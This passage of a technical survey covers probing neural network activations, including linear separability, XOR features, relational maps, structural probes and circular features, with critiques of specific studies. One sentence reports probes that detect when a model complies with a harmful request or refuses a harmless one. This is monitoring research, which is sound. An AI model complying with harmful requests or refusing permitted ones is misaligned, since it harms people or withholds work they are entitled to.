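The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the last from Nanda and colleagues. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the linear test for black and white, they got an error of about 25% at the best layer, somewhat higher than in the original experiment. Their untrained baseline was only 34–37% accurate, below the 47% a probe would get by always answering "empty", so it is not a useful comparison.

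The two definitions differ by an XOR with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. If the network represents ownership and turn along separate directions, no linear probe can separate black discs from white ones, but a non-linear probe can by combining the two.

The size of the error fits this explanation. About 53% of tiles are occupied, so a probe that recognized every empty tile but guessed the color of every disc would be wrong on about 26.5% of tiles. The linear probes for black and white did only slightly better. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for "black" would work if it were limited to those turns. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a concept, under one definition, is not linearly separable on one set of inputs, and the concept may still be separable under a closely related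 definition.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that tile to the activation vector at every layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues had earlier got an average of 0.12 errors with a more complicated method based on the non-linear probe.

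The board is also a rare case in which many probes are applied to the same vectors. Each of the 64 tiles has three possible states, which gives 192 yes-or-no concepts in 512 dimensions, and every board position has a label for all of them. At the best layer, the probes classified 99.6% of tiles correctly. If errors on different tiles were independent, the probes would classify all 64 tiles correctly in about 77% of positions.

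### Word forms in 25 models

Li and Subramani asked whether language models group words by meaning ("walk" with "walked") or by grammar ("walked" with "jumped"). They probed 25 models, from BERT Base (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion), using grammatically annotated text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, they fitted a linear ridge probe and a non-linear probe with 64 hidden units to identify either a word's lexeme (its base form) or its inflection (such as plural or past tense).

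Linear probes identified inflection at every layer, with about 90–100% accuracy in English and about 80–90% in Turkish, the hardest language. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorizing words could not account for the results.

Linear accuracy for lexemes started at 80–100% in English and fell in deeper layers. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. Selectivity stayed near zero in all languages, which Li and Subramani take as evidence that the probes relied on surface form. However, the control task may be a poor comparison here. A word's form determines its control label and usually its lexeme, so a probe that recognizes word forms can do both tasks. A more informative test would hold out some forms, for example by fitting the probe on "walk" and "walking" and testing it on "walked".

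The paper also computes a "linear separability gap", the selectivity of the non-linear probe minus that of the linear probe. The gap was negative on average for both tasks, because the non-linear probe's extra flexibility helped more with arbitrary labels than with real ones. The evidence is weak for the paper's claim that lexical identity becomes increasingly non-linear with depth. If the information had moved into a non-linear format, the non-linear probes should have stayed accurate as the linear ones declined, but they were only slightly more accurate than the linear ones.

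The difference between the tasks may also be partly due to the far larger number of lexemes than inflections, and to rare words and forms, on which both kinds of probe made most of their errors. Li and Subramani also shifted activation vectors from one inflection to another, but they used their own linear probes to judge whether the shift had worked. Unlike the Othello experiment, theirs did not test whether the model's output changed.

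### Easy and hard concepts in PoolBench

Agarwal's benchmark, PoolBench, covers concepts that belong to whole passages. It includes 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long, and covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each concept has 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. Average AUROC was above 0.90 for six concepts and between 0.70 and 0.90 for another six. For five others, both linear and non-linear probes performed near chance.

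This ranking largely follows how Agarwal chose the negative passages. For ten concepts, the negative passages came from different sources than the positive ones, while for the other seven they were copies of the positive passages with the relevant words removed or replaced.

| AUROC | Negatives from other sources | Negatives rewritten from the same passages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation, depression, narrative, planning | none |
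| 0.70–0.90 | toxicity, deference, film-review sentiment, numerical precision | frustration, conditionality |
| Near chance | none | causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality, density of negation |

The scores for the six easiest concepts may therefore partly reflect differences in subject or source, although Agarwal drew each concept from at least three kinds of text to reduce this. Averaging can lower the scores for the hardest concepts. If the rewriting removes a few words such as "because" from a 400-token passage, the average vector barely changes, even if a probe at the word itself could easily detect the concept.

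Agarwal concludes that the models represent the hard concepts poorly, because the non-linear probes scored 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear ones. A reference method that picks out the most influential tokens also stayed near chance for four of the five, which suggests that averaging does not fully explain the poor results. The small number of examples may also matter. Two of the models have vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so a probe can fit any labels on 1,400 training passages and easily miss a weak pattern among accidental ones.

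The paper is also inconsistent about two of these concepts, legal formality and density of negation. It lists them among those for which the non-linear probe was better by at least 0.03 on Llama and Gemma, yet reports that the non-linear probe was worse for both. The other concepts on that list (frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference) are better candidates for information that a linear probe partly misses.

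### Python constructs before and after training

Wilam's study compares a network before and after training. At a single layer of the residual stream, the median accuracy across 164 constructs was 0.653 before training and 0.998 after training on 4.19 billion tokens. No construct reached 0.99 before training, but 145 to 148 did at the three trained checkpoints. The lowest accuracy for any construct at those checkpoints was 0.902.

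These figures are for held-out prompt structures. Perfect accuracy on the training data would have meant little with 2,240 dimensions and at most 2,880 prompts per construct. The untrained result also shows that random features alone do not make these distinctions easy to read at this width, although two hidden numbers were easy to read in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation.

The contrasts may be easier than the number of constructs suggests, because most of the negative prompts contain the word in a string, a comment or a name. A single direction for "working code" could therefore separate many constructs. Applying the probe for one construct to the prompts of another would test this. For some constructs, the surrounding code also differed between the positive and negative sets. For eight compound statements, such as "for" and "if", the share of prompts containing some neighboring construct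 differed by 19 to 68 percentage points.

A harder test compared two grammatical roles of the same word, such as "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension (a compact expression that builds a list). Accuracy rose from 0.68–0.75 in the untrained network to a median of 0.999 at the first trained checkpoint. So a general "working code" direction cannot explain all the results.

Wilam concludes that accuracy is too close to its maximum to track learning. The average distance of held-out prompts from the boundary, in the probe's own units, kept changing. Its median rose from 3.2 before training to 13.8 at 4.19 billion tokens and 16.5 at 83.9 billion, then fell to 14.8 at the end of pretraining.

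### Word categories from signs alone

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tried to detect 175 categories of words, such as animals, emotions and professions, without fitting any weights. They gave each model one token at a time and recorded only the sign of each coordinate of its activation vector.

1. For each coordinate, compare the share of category words with a positive sign, p, with the share in the whole vocabulary, q. The coordinate's score is (1 + |p − q|)/2.
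2. Keep the coordinates with a score of at least 0.75. For example, one that is positive for 90% of animal words and 40% of all tokens just qualifies.
3. Score any token by the fraction of the selected coordinates that have the sign typical of the category.

This is a linear probe with equal weights, applied to the signs instead of the original numbers. Its average AUROC (the same measure as in PoolBench) was between 0.995 and 1.000 on four language models. The main test used the same 50 words per category to select the coordinates and to measure success. On held-out words, the method scored 0.990 in one model, Gemma 3-4B, for the 153 categories with enough single-token words. In untrained networks, it detected at most 11 of the 175 categories.

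Even with these scores, the separation is not exact. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and an average AUROC of 0.998, so a typical word in a 50-word category has more than 50 outside tokens ranked above it. Some of those tokens may belong to the category but be missing from the list.

In running text, the average AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model. The method captured some effects of context. For words with two meanings in different categories, it gave the higher score in the appropriate context 69–83% of the time.

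Nalagatla and colleagues also searched automatically for categories, meaning groups of tokens with similar signs. They report between 37,000 and 682,000 categories per catalog, typically with around 20 tokens each. The procedure merges two groups only if they share at least 90% of the distinct tokens in the two groups, so groups that overlap by 80% count as separate categories. The paper reports an average overlap of 0.000 between groups, but an average over billions of pairs could be that low even if every group had several near duplicates.

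In a high-dimensional space, a very large number of token groups can be linearly separable. If Mistral's sign patterns were completely random, they would be nearly orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe could almost certainly separate a random group of 17 tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A catalog of separable groups is therefore informative only because its groups also had to share more signs than expected by chance.

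### Why the successes do not add up to a joint count

The surveys show that linear probes can read many concepts one at a time, on inputs chosen to test each concept, and that training makes many of these concepts much easier to read. But the number of successful probes doesn't measure how many concepts are separable together on natural text.

The main reason is that most of the labels are missing. The sign matrix from the earlier sections has a label for every input and concept, but Wilam's experiment tests each probe only on prompts for its own construct. Filling in the missing labels could make the task much harder. When each input is labeled for only one concept, a single dimension is enough for any number of concepts, because we can represent an input by 1 if it has that concept and −1 if it does not, and the same probe then gets every label right. Separate tests of 164 concepts therefore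 place no useful lower limit on the dimension.

Natural text also has a different balance of positives and negatives. Suppose a concept occurs in one token out of 1,000, and its probe is right on 99% of tokens with the concept and 99% of those without it. The probe's accuracy on a balanced test set is 99%, but in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text it flags 99 of the 100 tokens with the concept and 999 tokens without it.

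Small error rates also accumulate across concepts. If 164 probes each had an accuracy of 99% on the same inputs and their errors were independent, all of them would be right on only about 19% of inputs. At 99.9% accuracy, they would all be right on about 85%.

The Othello experiment has no missing labels, but it tests fewer concepts than there are dimensions, and its domain is very small. The 175 word categories also have nearly complete labels, because each category is tested against the whole vocabulary. But few of them apply to any one token, and in theory such sparse concepts need very few dimensions. A direct measurement for a language model would involve labeling the same natural passages for every concept, fitting all the probes to the same layer, and counting how many probes stay below a fixed error rate on new text.

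## Linear probes for relations and pairs of concepts

A linear map from the subject's vector (e.g. Miles Davis) to the object's (e.g. trumpet) can sometimes replace a language model's computation of the relation between them.

### Which relations a linear map can decode

Hernandez and colleagues tested such maps on 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 about common sense, 6 about language and 7 reflecting social biases, such as the gender people associate with a job. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and they used only the facts it completed correctly.

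Let F(s) be the final-layer vector that the model computes from the subject's vector s, given a prompt for the relation. Close to one example s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀),

where W_ij is the rate at which coordinate i of the output changes with coordinate j of s. As described earlier, the map averages this approximation over eight examples. The prompt for each example contained the other seven. If F were exactly linear, every example would give the same W.

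For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model on most subjects. It failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies. For the relation between a company and its CEO, none of the linear methods tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

These failures are unlikely to be due to a lack of dimensions. A table in which each company has one CEO has a sign rank of at most 3, so suitably arranged vectors would need no more than three dimensions. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode the answer linearly at a single layer, so it may use several. A probe fitted to many labeled pairs might also succeed where a map estimated from eight derivatives fails.

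To test whether the maps describe something the model uses, they inverted the maps to edit the model's answers. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", for example, they added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the subject's vector, where o and o′ are the output vectors for "trumpet" and "guitar". In practice, they used a low-rank approximation of the inverse, because small errors in W can make the exact inverse unstable. For almost all relations, these edits changed the answer as intended more often than the map reproduced the model's original answer.

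The maps can also recover facts that the model fails to state. In one test, each prompt repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before a request for the fact. GPT-J ranked the true answer first for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first for 54%.

### Frequency and what the subject's vector contains

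Linear maps work better for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen of the factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of text and counted every training sequence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact.

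The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together correlated at 0.82 with the success rate of edits like the one from "trumpet" to "guitar". The correlation was lower for the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Average edit success exceeded 90% once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations above these thresholds had good maps even at early checkpoints, so the number of joint occurrences mattered more than the stage of training.

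Some relations below the thresholds also had good maps, so high frequency is not necessary. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size. The study also did not alter the training data, so some other property of common facts could make them linear.

A model can also answer accurately about a relation for which no good map exists. With examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

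Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that success depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains. On OLMo-3-7B, the map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They tried to predict such differences without using the relation:

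1. Take a neutral prompt, "X is known for", and compute the derivative matrix for other subjects of the same type, such as other countries.
2. Apply the average matrix to the subject's vector, or to its difference from the other subjects' vectors, and rank all tokens by the resulting scores.
3. Find the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation.

Across 28 relations, the typical rank of the answers correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. If "Paris" is already prominent among the model's associations with France, a linear map for capitals is more likely to succeed. The method underestimated how well the maps worked for relations with few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, and overestimated it for relations such as "is the father of", where almost every subject has a different answer.

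Comparing only the first token of each answer can overstate how well a map works. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the first token of the model's answer was "University". A map that always gave that token would match the model 59% of the time without containing any information about individual people. Merullo and colleagues similarly excluded the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each map's layer and scaling using the same subjects on which they then measured its success, so the reported rates are somewhat too high.

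### Squared distances in a sentence tree

A linear map is poorly suited to grammar, where the relation of interest is the distance between two words in a sentence. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree of links between words. In "The cat chased mice", the verb "chased" is at the top, "cat" and "mice" attach to it, and "The" attaches to "cat", so the distance from "The" to "mice" is three links.

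In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a structural probe that uses the activation vectors of two words to estimate the number of links between them in the sentence's syntax tree. For words with vectors x and y, the estimate is the squared length of B(x − y), where the matrix B is the probe's only parameter. Training fits B so that these estimates match the numbers of links in the known trees of a set of sentences.

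Squared distances can represent any tree exactly. We can give each link its own axis and set a word's coordinate on that axis to 1 if the link is on the path from the top of the tree to the word, and to 0 otherwise.

| Word | Link chased–cat | Link cat–The | Link chased–mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors for "The" and "mice" differ by 1 in all three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3. In general, two words' vectors differ only in the coordinates for the links between them, so their squared distance equals the number of links. Unsquared distances cannot match the number of links for a verb with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other dependents. The verb would then be the midpoint of every pair of dependents, which is impossible for three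 separate points.

The probe is quadratic in the activations. If M = BᵀB, its output is

x·Mx + y·My − 2x·My.

The last term is a bilinear score, and each of the other two depends on only one word. The output is therefore a weighted sum of products of coordinates, which no weighted sum of the coordinates themselves could reproduce.

Finding which of two linked words depends on the other requires more than the distance between them. Hewitt and Manning's second probe estimates a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of Bx, and the deeper word in each link is the dependent. In the table, the squared lengths are 0 for "chased", 1 for "cat" and "mice", and 2 for "The".

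Representing exact distances in a tree takes more dimensions than representing the signs of a relation. After multiplication by B, the vectors for a tree of n words must span n − 1 dimensions, because the squared distances determine their shape. A 65-word sentence therefore needs 64 dimensions, whereas three are enough for a score whose sign shows which words are above which others.

### Two properties stored as a sum

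Quadratic probes are also necessary for some combinations of concepts. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no properties, p and q, only as a sum of directions:

x = c + p·a + q·b,

where p and q are 0 or 1, and c stays the same. For any linear probe, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have the same sum as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the earlier argument about four points applies. No linear probe can read XOR or its opposite, equality, whatever the number of dimensions. If the four combinations are equally common, the most a probe can achieve is 75%, for example by detecting whether at least one property holds.

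A linear probe can read XOR if the vector also contains a term pq·g, where g is not a weighted sum of a and b. This term appears only when both properties hold, and it plays the same role as the product coordinate we added to the four points.

The additional term can be very small. Suppose a, b and g are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 1 and 0.1. The best boundary for XOR is then 0.025 from the nearest vectors, compared with 0.5 for the best boundary for p. Perfect accuracy on XOR therefore does not mean that the network represents it as strongly as the original properties.

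### XORs of unrelated properties in language models

In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024), Sam Marks tested whether a language model makes XORs of features readable. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had suggested that it might, even when it had no obvious use for them. Marks expected to prove Shah wrong but concluded that Shah was right.

The inputs were about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and as many negated with "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks took the activation vector at the final period from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B and fitted linear probes to 80% of the statements. The vectors have 5,120 dimensions, more than twice the number of training statements, so only accuracy on the remaining 20% counts as evidence.

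Linear probes detected with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (the XOR of the two). A further test split the statements into those with and without "not" and subtracted each group's average vector from the vectors in that group. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but one could still detect the XOR. Other pairs gave similar results, including inputs that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

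A negated statement is true exactly when the city is not in the named country, so "the statement is true" XOR "the statement contains 'not'" is equivalent to "the city is in the country". Computing this relation is useful for a model that represents geographic facts, while the XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no similar use.

Commenters' replications were less clear. In one, probes on another model read a speaker's name and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy, but read their XOR with at most 75%, the level a probe can reach without any XOR signal. In another, XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. Commenters also noticed that some probes in a control experiment were right much less than half the time. Marks attributed this to how the data were split, since a word that is unusually common among true statements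 in the training set must be unusually rare among them in the test set. Accuracies far below 50% did not recur with a larger dataset of 10,000 texts.

### Where the XORs might come from

Random non-linear layers alone do not seem to explain why probes can detect XORs. When Marks shuffled the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they no longer exceeded 75% accuracy on the XOR. In a commenter's simulation with small random networks, XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each property. Language models may contain enough repetition for this effect to contribute.

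The by-product could also come from useful computation. Attention heads have a limited total weight to distribute among earlier tokens, so a head that copies information about both properties may copy slightly less about each when both are present. This would add a small term like pq·g to the vector. Marks favored a related explanation, in which many useful features each correlate weakly with the combination and a probe adds up their signals.

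Alternatively, the model may compute many combinations because they are useful. Early layers do not have the results of later processing, so computing combinations that later layers might need could help. Another commenter proposed that circuits for other logical operations make XOR readable too. For example, p XOR q equals p + q − 2(p AND q), so linear readouts of p, q and p AND q can be combined to give XOR. This fits the pairwise-AND task, where training produced dense circuits with many shared neurons.

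A model cannot make every combination of many properties readable. Making the XOR of every subset of 25 properties readable would take at least 5,793 dimensions by Forster's bound, more than LLaMA-2-13B has. XORs of pairs need far fewer dimensions. With 100 properties, giving each property and each of the 4,950 pairs its own axis takes 5,050 dimensions.

### What readable XORs mean for new data

Linearly readable XORs could make ordinary concept probes fail on new data. Suppose we fit a probe for p on inputs where q is always absent. On these inputs, p and p XOR q have the same value, so the probe can use the directions for both. When q is present, p XOR q is the opposite of p, so its direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

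The damage depends on the strength of the XOR direction. Suppose each property takes the value 1 or −1, and the directions for p, q and their XOR are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 1 and s. The widest-margin probe for p then gives scores of ±(1 + s²) on the training inputs, which shrink to ±(1 − s²) on inputs where q is present.

| Strength of XOR, s | Score when q is absent | Score when q is present |
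|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

When s is 1, the probe's output gives no information about p on the new inputs. When s is small, the probe loses some margin but still classifies correctly, provided that other features do not interfere too much. Training on inputs with and without q would solve the problem for q, but any other property that stays constant in the training data could cause the same problem.

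If XORs are incidental, s should be small, and smaller still for combinations of three or more properties. If the model computes them because they are useful, s should be larger for more useful XORs, and probes should generalize worst across properties whose XOR is useful. Marks's results fit this last prediction. A truth probe fitted to Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one fitted to ordinary statements worked less well on negated ones. The XOR of truth and "not" is whether the city is in the country, which is useful to compute, while the XOR of truth and the speaker's name has no obvious use.

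The variation in the activation vectors also suggests that arbitrary XORs are weak. When directions were ranked by variation, the presence of "not" was visible along the first and the presence of "Alice" along the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward. Both kinds of explanation allow for weak arbitrary XORs, so this does not show whether the XORs are incidental.

### Which non-linear probes are independent of coordinates

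If linear probes cannot read a combination of concepts, researchers must choose among many kinds of non-linear probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) base this choice on the fact that networks with different activation vectors can behave identically. For example, multiplying every final-layer vector by an invertible matrix doesn't change the outputs if we adjust the output weights to compensate. They prove that, under standard conditions, two networks with the same outputs must have final-layer vectors related by an invertible affine map, which is multiplication by an invertible matrix followed by a shift.

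A conclusion about what a network represents should not depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems the network uses. Lee and Kondor therefore require that an affine change of coordinates turn every score in a probe family into a score in the same family. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only continuous families that meet these requirements, apart from the one that contains only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

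The case of one coordinate shows why:

1. If a finite-dimensional family stays the same under shifts, it can contain only sums of polynomials, exponentials and waves, and products of these.
2. Stretching the coordinate turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so a finite-dimensional family cannot contain them all. The same argument rules out waves.
3. Only polynomials remain. If the family contains x², it also contains (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, so it includes the lower degrees too.

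Linear probes with a constant term are polynomials of degree at most one. Bilinear scores and structural probes have degree two in the concatenated vectors of the two items. Probes that use only the squares of individual coordinates do not form a family that is preserved under rotation, because a rotation can turn x₁² into an expression containing x₁x₂.

The theorem does not rule out every other useful probe. For example, neural networks with 64 hidden units also keep their form under an affine change of coordinates, but the sum of two of them can need 128 units, so they do not form a linear space. The result about equivalent networks applies only to the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify other probes.

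### Equality and agreement between words

Lee and Kondor compared linear and quadratic probes on artificial data. They used a random affine map to embed two properties, each with a value of 1 or −1, in 64 dimensions, and the probes had to predict whether the two values were equal. Linear probes were 50.1% accurate, while quadratic probes, which can use the product of the two values, were 100% accurate.

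Harder versions need polynomials of higher degree. If the labels of 2N points around a circle alternate between yes and no, the score has to change sign 2N times, but a polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign on a circle at most 2N − 2 times. In experiments with N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 performed at chance, while those of degree N were 98.5–99.5% accurate on new points.

A test on language models used agreement between subjects and verbs, which holds when both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor fitted 30 linear probes to individual words in annotated English text. For each subject and verb, they joined the two sets of scores into a list S of 60 numbers and fitted another probe to it. The most successful was a rank-1 quadratic probe, which has the form

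(u·S + c)(v·S + e) + a linear function of S.

The first factor can detect the subject's number and the second the verb's. The table gives the AUROC of each probe for three sizes of the Pythia language model.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
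| 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe did worse than the rank-1 probe because it overfitted. It can represent any rank-1 probe, but it has 1,891 coefficients, about ten times as many as the rank-1 version, and its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995.

The linear probes' scores of more than 0.7 could result from unequal numbers of singular and plural words, in which case they would not conflict with the proof about equality. If 62% of subjects and verbs were singular and the pairs were random, most agreeing pairs would be singular, and adding the two words' scores for "singular" would give an AUROC of 0.73.

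The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model had never processed them together. The experiment therefore shows that the grammatical number of each word can be read separately and that a product combines the two correctly. It does not test whether the model represents or uses agreement. Linear and bilinear probes on the original activation vectors scored 20 to 32 points lower than the rank-1 probe on S, so first selecting useful features with linear probes was important to the rank-1 probe's success.

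The same approach helped detect when a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is the XOR of "the request is harmful" and "the model refuses". With one probe score for each property, a linear combination had an AUROC of 0.906 and a rank-1 quadratic probe had 0.976.

### Relations between objects in images

A relation probe can appear to work without comparing the two items. If false captions tend to be shorter than true ones, for example, a probe can ignore the images. Zhou and Xiang (2026), in *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, prevent this by taking two images, u₁ and u₂, with correct captions v₁ and v₂, and swapping the captions. A probe passes when

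s(u₁, v₁) + s(u₂, v₂) > s(u₁, v₂) + s(u₂, v₁).

Both sides contain the same images and captions, so any score of the form f(u) + g(v) gives them equal totals, as in the XOR proof. A tie counts as half right, so only a score that includes an interaction between image and caption can do better than chance.

Zhou and Xiang applied the test to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors so that the vectors of a matching image and caption have similar directions. They kept CLIP fixed and trained bilinear probes of limited rank on its vectors. In the strictest tests, both objects in a caption also appeared in the other image, so recognizing the objects was not enough to choose correctly. The table shows the share of comparisons that CLIP's own similarity score and a rank-64 probe got right, where chance is 0.5.

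| Relation | CLIP similarity | Rank-64 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Left/right, first test | 0.511 | 0.490 |
| Left/right, second test | 0.536 | 0.505 |
| Above/below | 0.527 | 0.659 |
| Different relations between the same two objects | 0.495 | 0.599 |
| Relative size | 0.763 | 0.787 |

The bilinear form s(u, v) = u·Wv helps locate the problem, because the difference between the two sides of the test is (u₁ − u₂)·W(v₁ − v₂). Raising the rank of W lets the probe compare the images and captions along more directions, but it cannot help if their vectors lack the relevant differences. For size, accuracy rose from 0.687 at rank 1 to 0.796 at rank 16. For left/right, it stayed between 0.489 and 0.518 at every rank from 1 to 64.

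The left/right relation does not inherently need a high rank. If an image vector contained both objects' horizontal positions in a suitable form, a single comparison would be enough, just as "greater than" needs only two dimensions. The likely cause is that CLIP's whole-image vectors do not contain these positions in a form that a bilinear probe can use. The positions might still be readable from CLIP's vectors for individual parts of an image, which this test did not cover.

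Passing the test is also easier than separating all true pairs from all false ones. Suppose the correct pairs score 0.9 and 0.3, while the swapped pairs score 0.5 for the first image and 0.4 for the second. The probe passes because the correct total is higher (1.2 against 0.9), but it gives the wrong caption a higher score for the second image, and no threshold separates the correct pairs from the swapped ones. The score of 0.787 for size therefore shows that CLIP's vectors contain usable information about relative size, but not that a single threshold would classify 78.7% of pairs correctly.

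## Where exact linear separation fails in learned representations

The dimension counts in the earlier sections assume that the labels record the intended concept. Many also assume that each concept has one fixed direction and that an activation vector is exactly a sum of these directions. Trained networks violate these assumptions in several ways, and a direction that separates a concept on one dataset can fail on another.

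### Labels that match the source of the data

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used probes to test whether a language model represents three types of reasoning differently. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning (generalizing from examples) and αNLI for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, linear probes on the last token of each problem classified held-out problems by type with 100% accuracy.

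The probes may have detected something unrelated to reasoning. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, with all the deductive problems taken from LogiQA, so a probe for the benchmark has exactly the same labels as a probe for the type of reasoning. The benchmarks also differ in format. αNLI problems have two answer options and the others have four, so the number of options alone is enough to classify two thirds of the problems correctly. (The paper reports 33.3% for this test, which seems too low.) There must be other clues too, because the probes were still nearly perfect when they only had to distinguish LogiQA from ARC, which both have four options.

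In the main control, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, then subtracted the prediction. Probes on the residuals were about 33.5% accurate, which is chance for three types. The researchers conclude that format explains all of the separation.

However, this procedure would produce almost the same result for any concept. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts leaves the three groups with nearly identical average vectors. Two groups with the same average are never linearly separable, because a boundary between the groups would also have to separate their averages. If all the French sentences in a dataset came from one website, subtracting everything that the website predicts would likewise remove the concept "in French". Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, and suggest removing only the number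 of options and the response length. An experiment with one benchmark per type can't detect representations of reasoning, so their result doesn't show that the model has none.

They also tested the model's behavior by comparing its written solutions with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. That is only nine points above chance, but if the test used all 750 solutions, the difference is about five standard errors, so the solutions probably did differ somewhat between types.

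In a causal test, the researchers added the difference between two types' average vectors to the model's activations while it was answering. This corrected 40.0% of the problems the model had previously got wrong. Random directions corrected 31.7% on average, and 5 of the 20 did at least as well as the difference vector. The test used at most 15 problems, so the gap amounts to about one problem. The test gives no evidence that the direction matters, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

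Control tasks would not have exposed the problem, because they measure how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels. Here the probe learned a rule that worked on new problems, but the rule may have been about the wrong concept. A better test would vary the type of reasoning within one benchmark while keeping the format the same.

### Weekdays on a circle

Even with the right labels, a concept may not have a direction of its own. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split its coordinates into two parts that vary independently or that never occur together.

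One way to find circular features is to group the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity and rebuild the activation vectors from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and those from another group did the same for the months.

They then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the vector's position on the circle from one day to another and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circle isn't enough for a model to calculate with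 it.

A line divides a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe in the plane of the circle can fit a labeling of the seven days only if the "yes" days are consecutive. There are 42 such arcs (seven starting days and six lengths), plus the labelings "every day" and "no day", which makes 44 of the 128 possible labelings. Cover's formula gives the same count for seven points in a plane. The margins below assume that the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one.

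| Concept | Separable in the plane? | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | yes | 0.19 |
| Saturday or Sunday | yes | 0.34 |
| Friday, Saturday or Sunday | yes | 0.42 |
| Monday, Wednesday or Friday | no | none |

The last concept is not linearly separable because the line from Monday to Wednesday crosses the line from Tuesday to Thursday, just as the diagonals cross in the XOR square. A polynomial probe on the two coordinates needs degree three to classify the days correctly, since the label changes six times around the circle.

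These limits apply only to probes restricted to the plane. A probe on the full vector can use differences between the days in other directions. If the average vectors for the seven days span six dimensions, the probe can fit all 128 two-class labelings of those averages, though perhaps with a very small margin.

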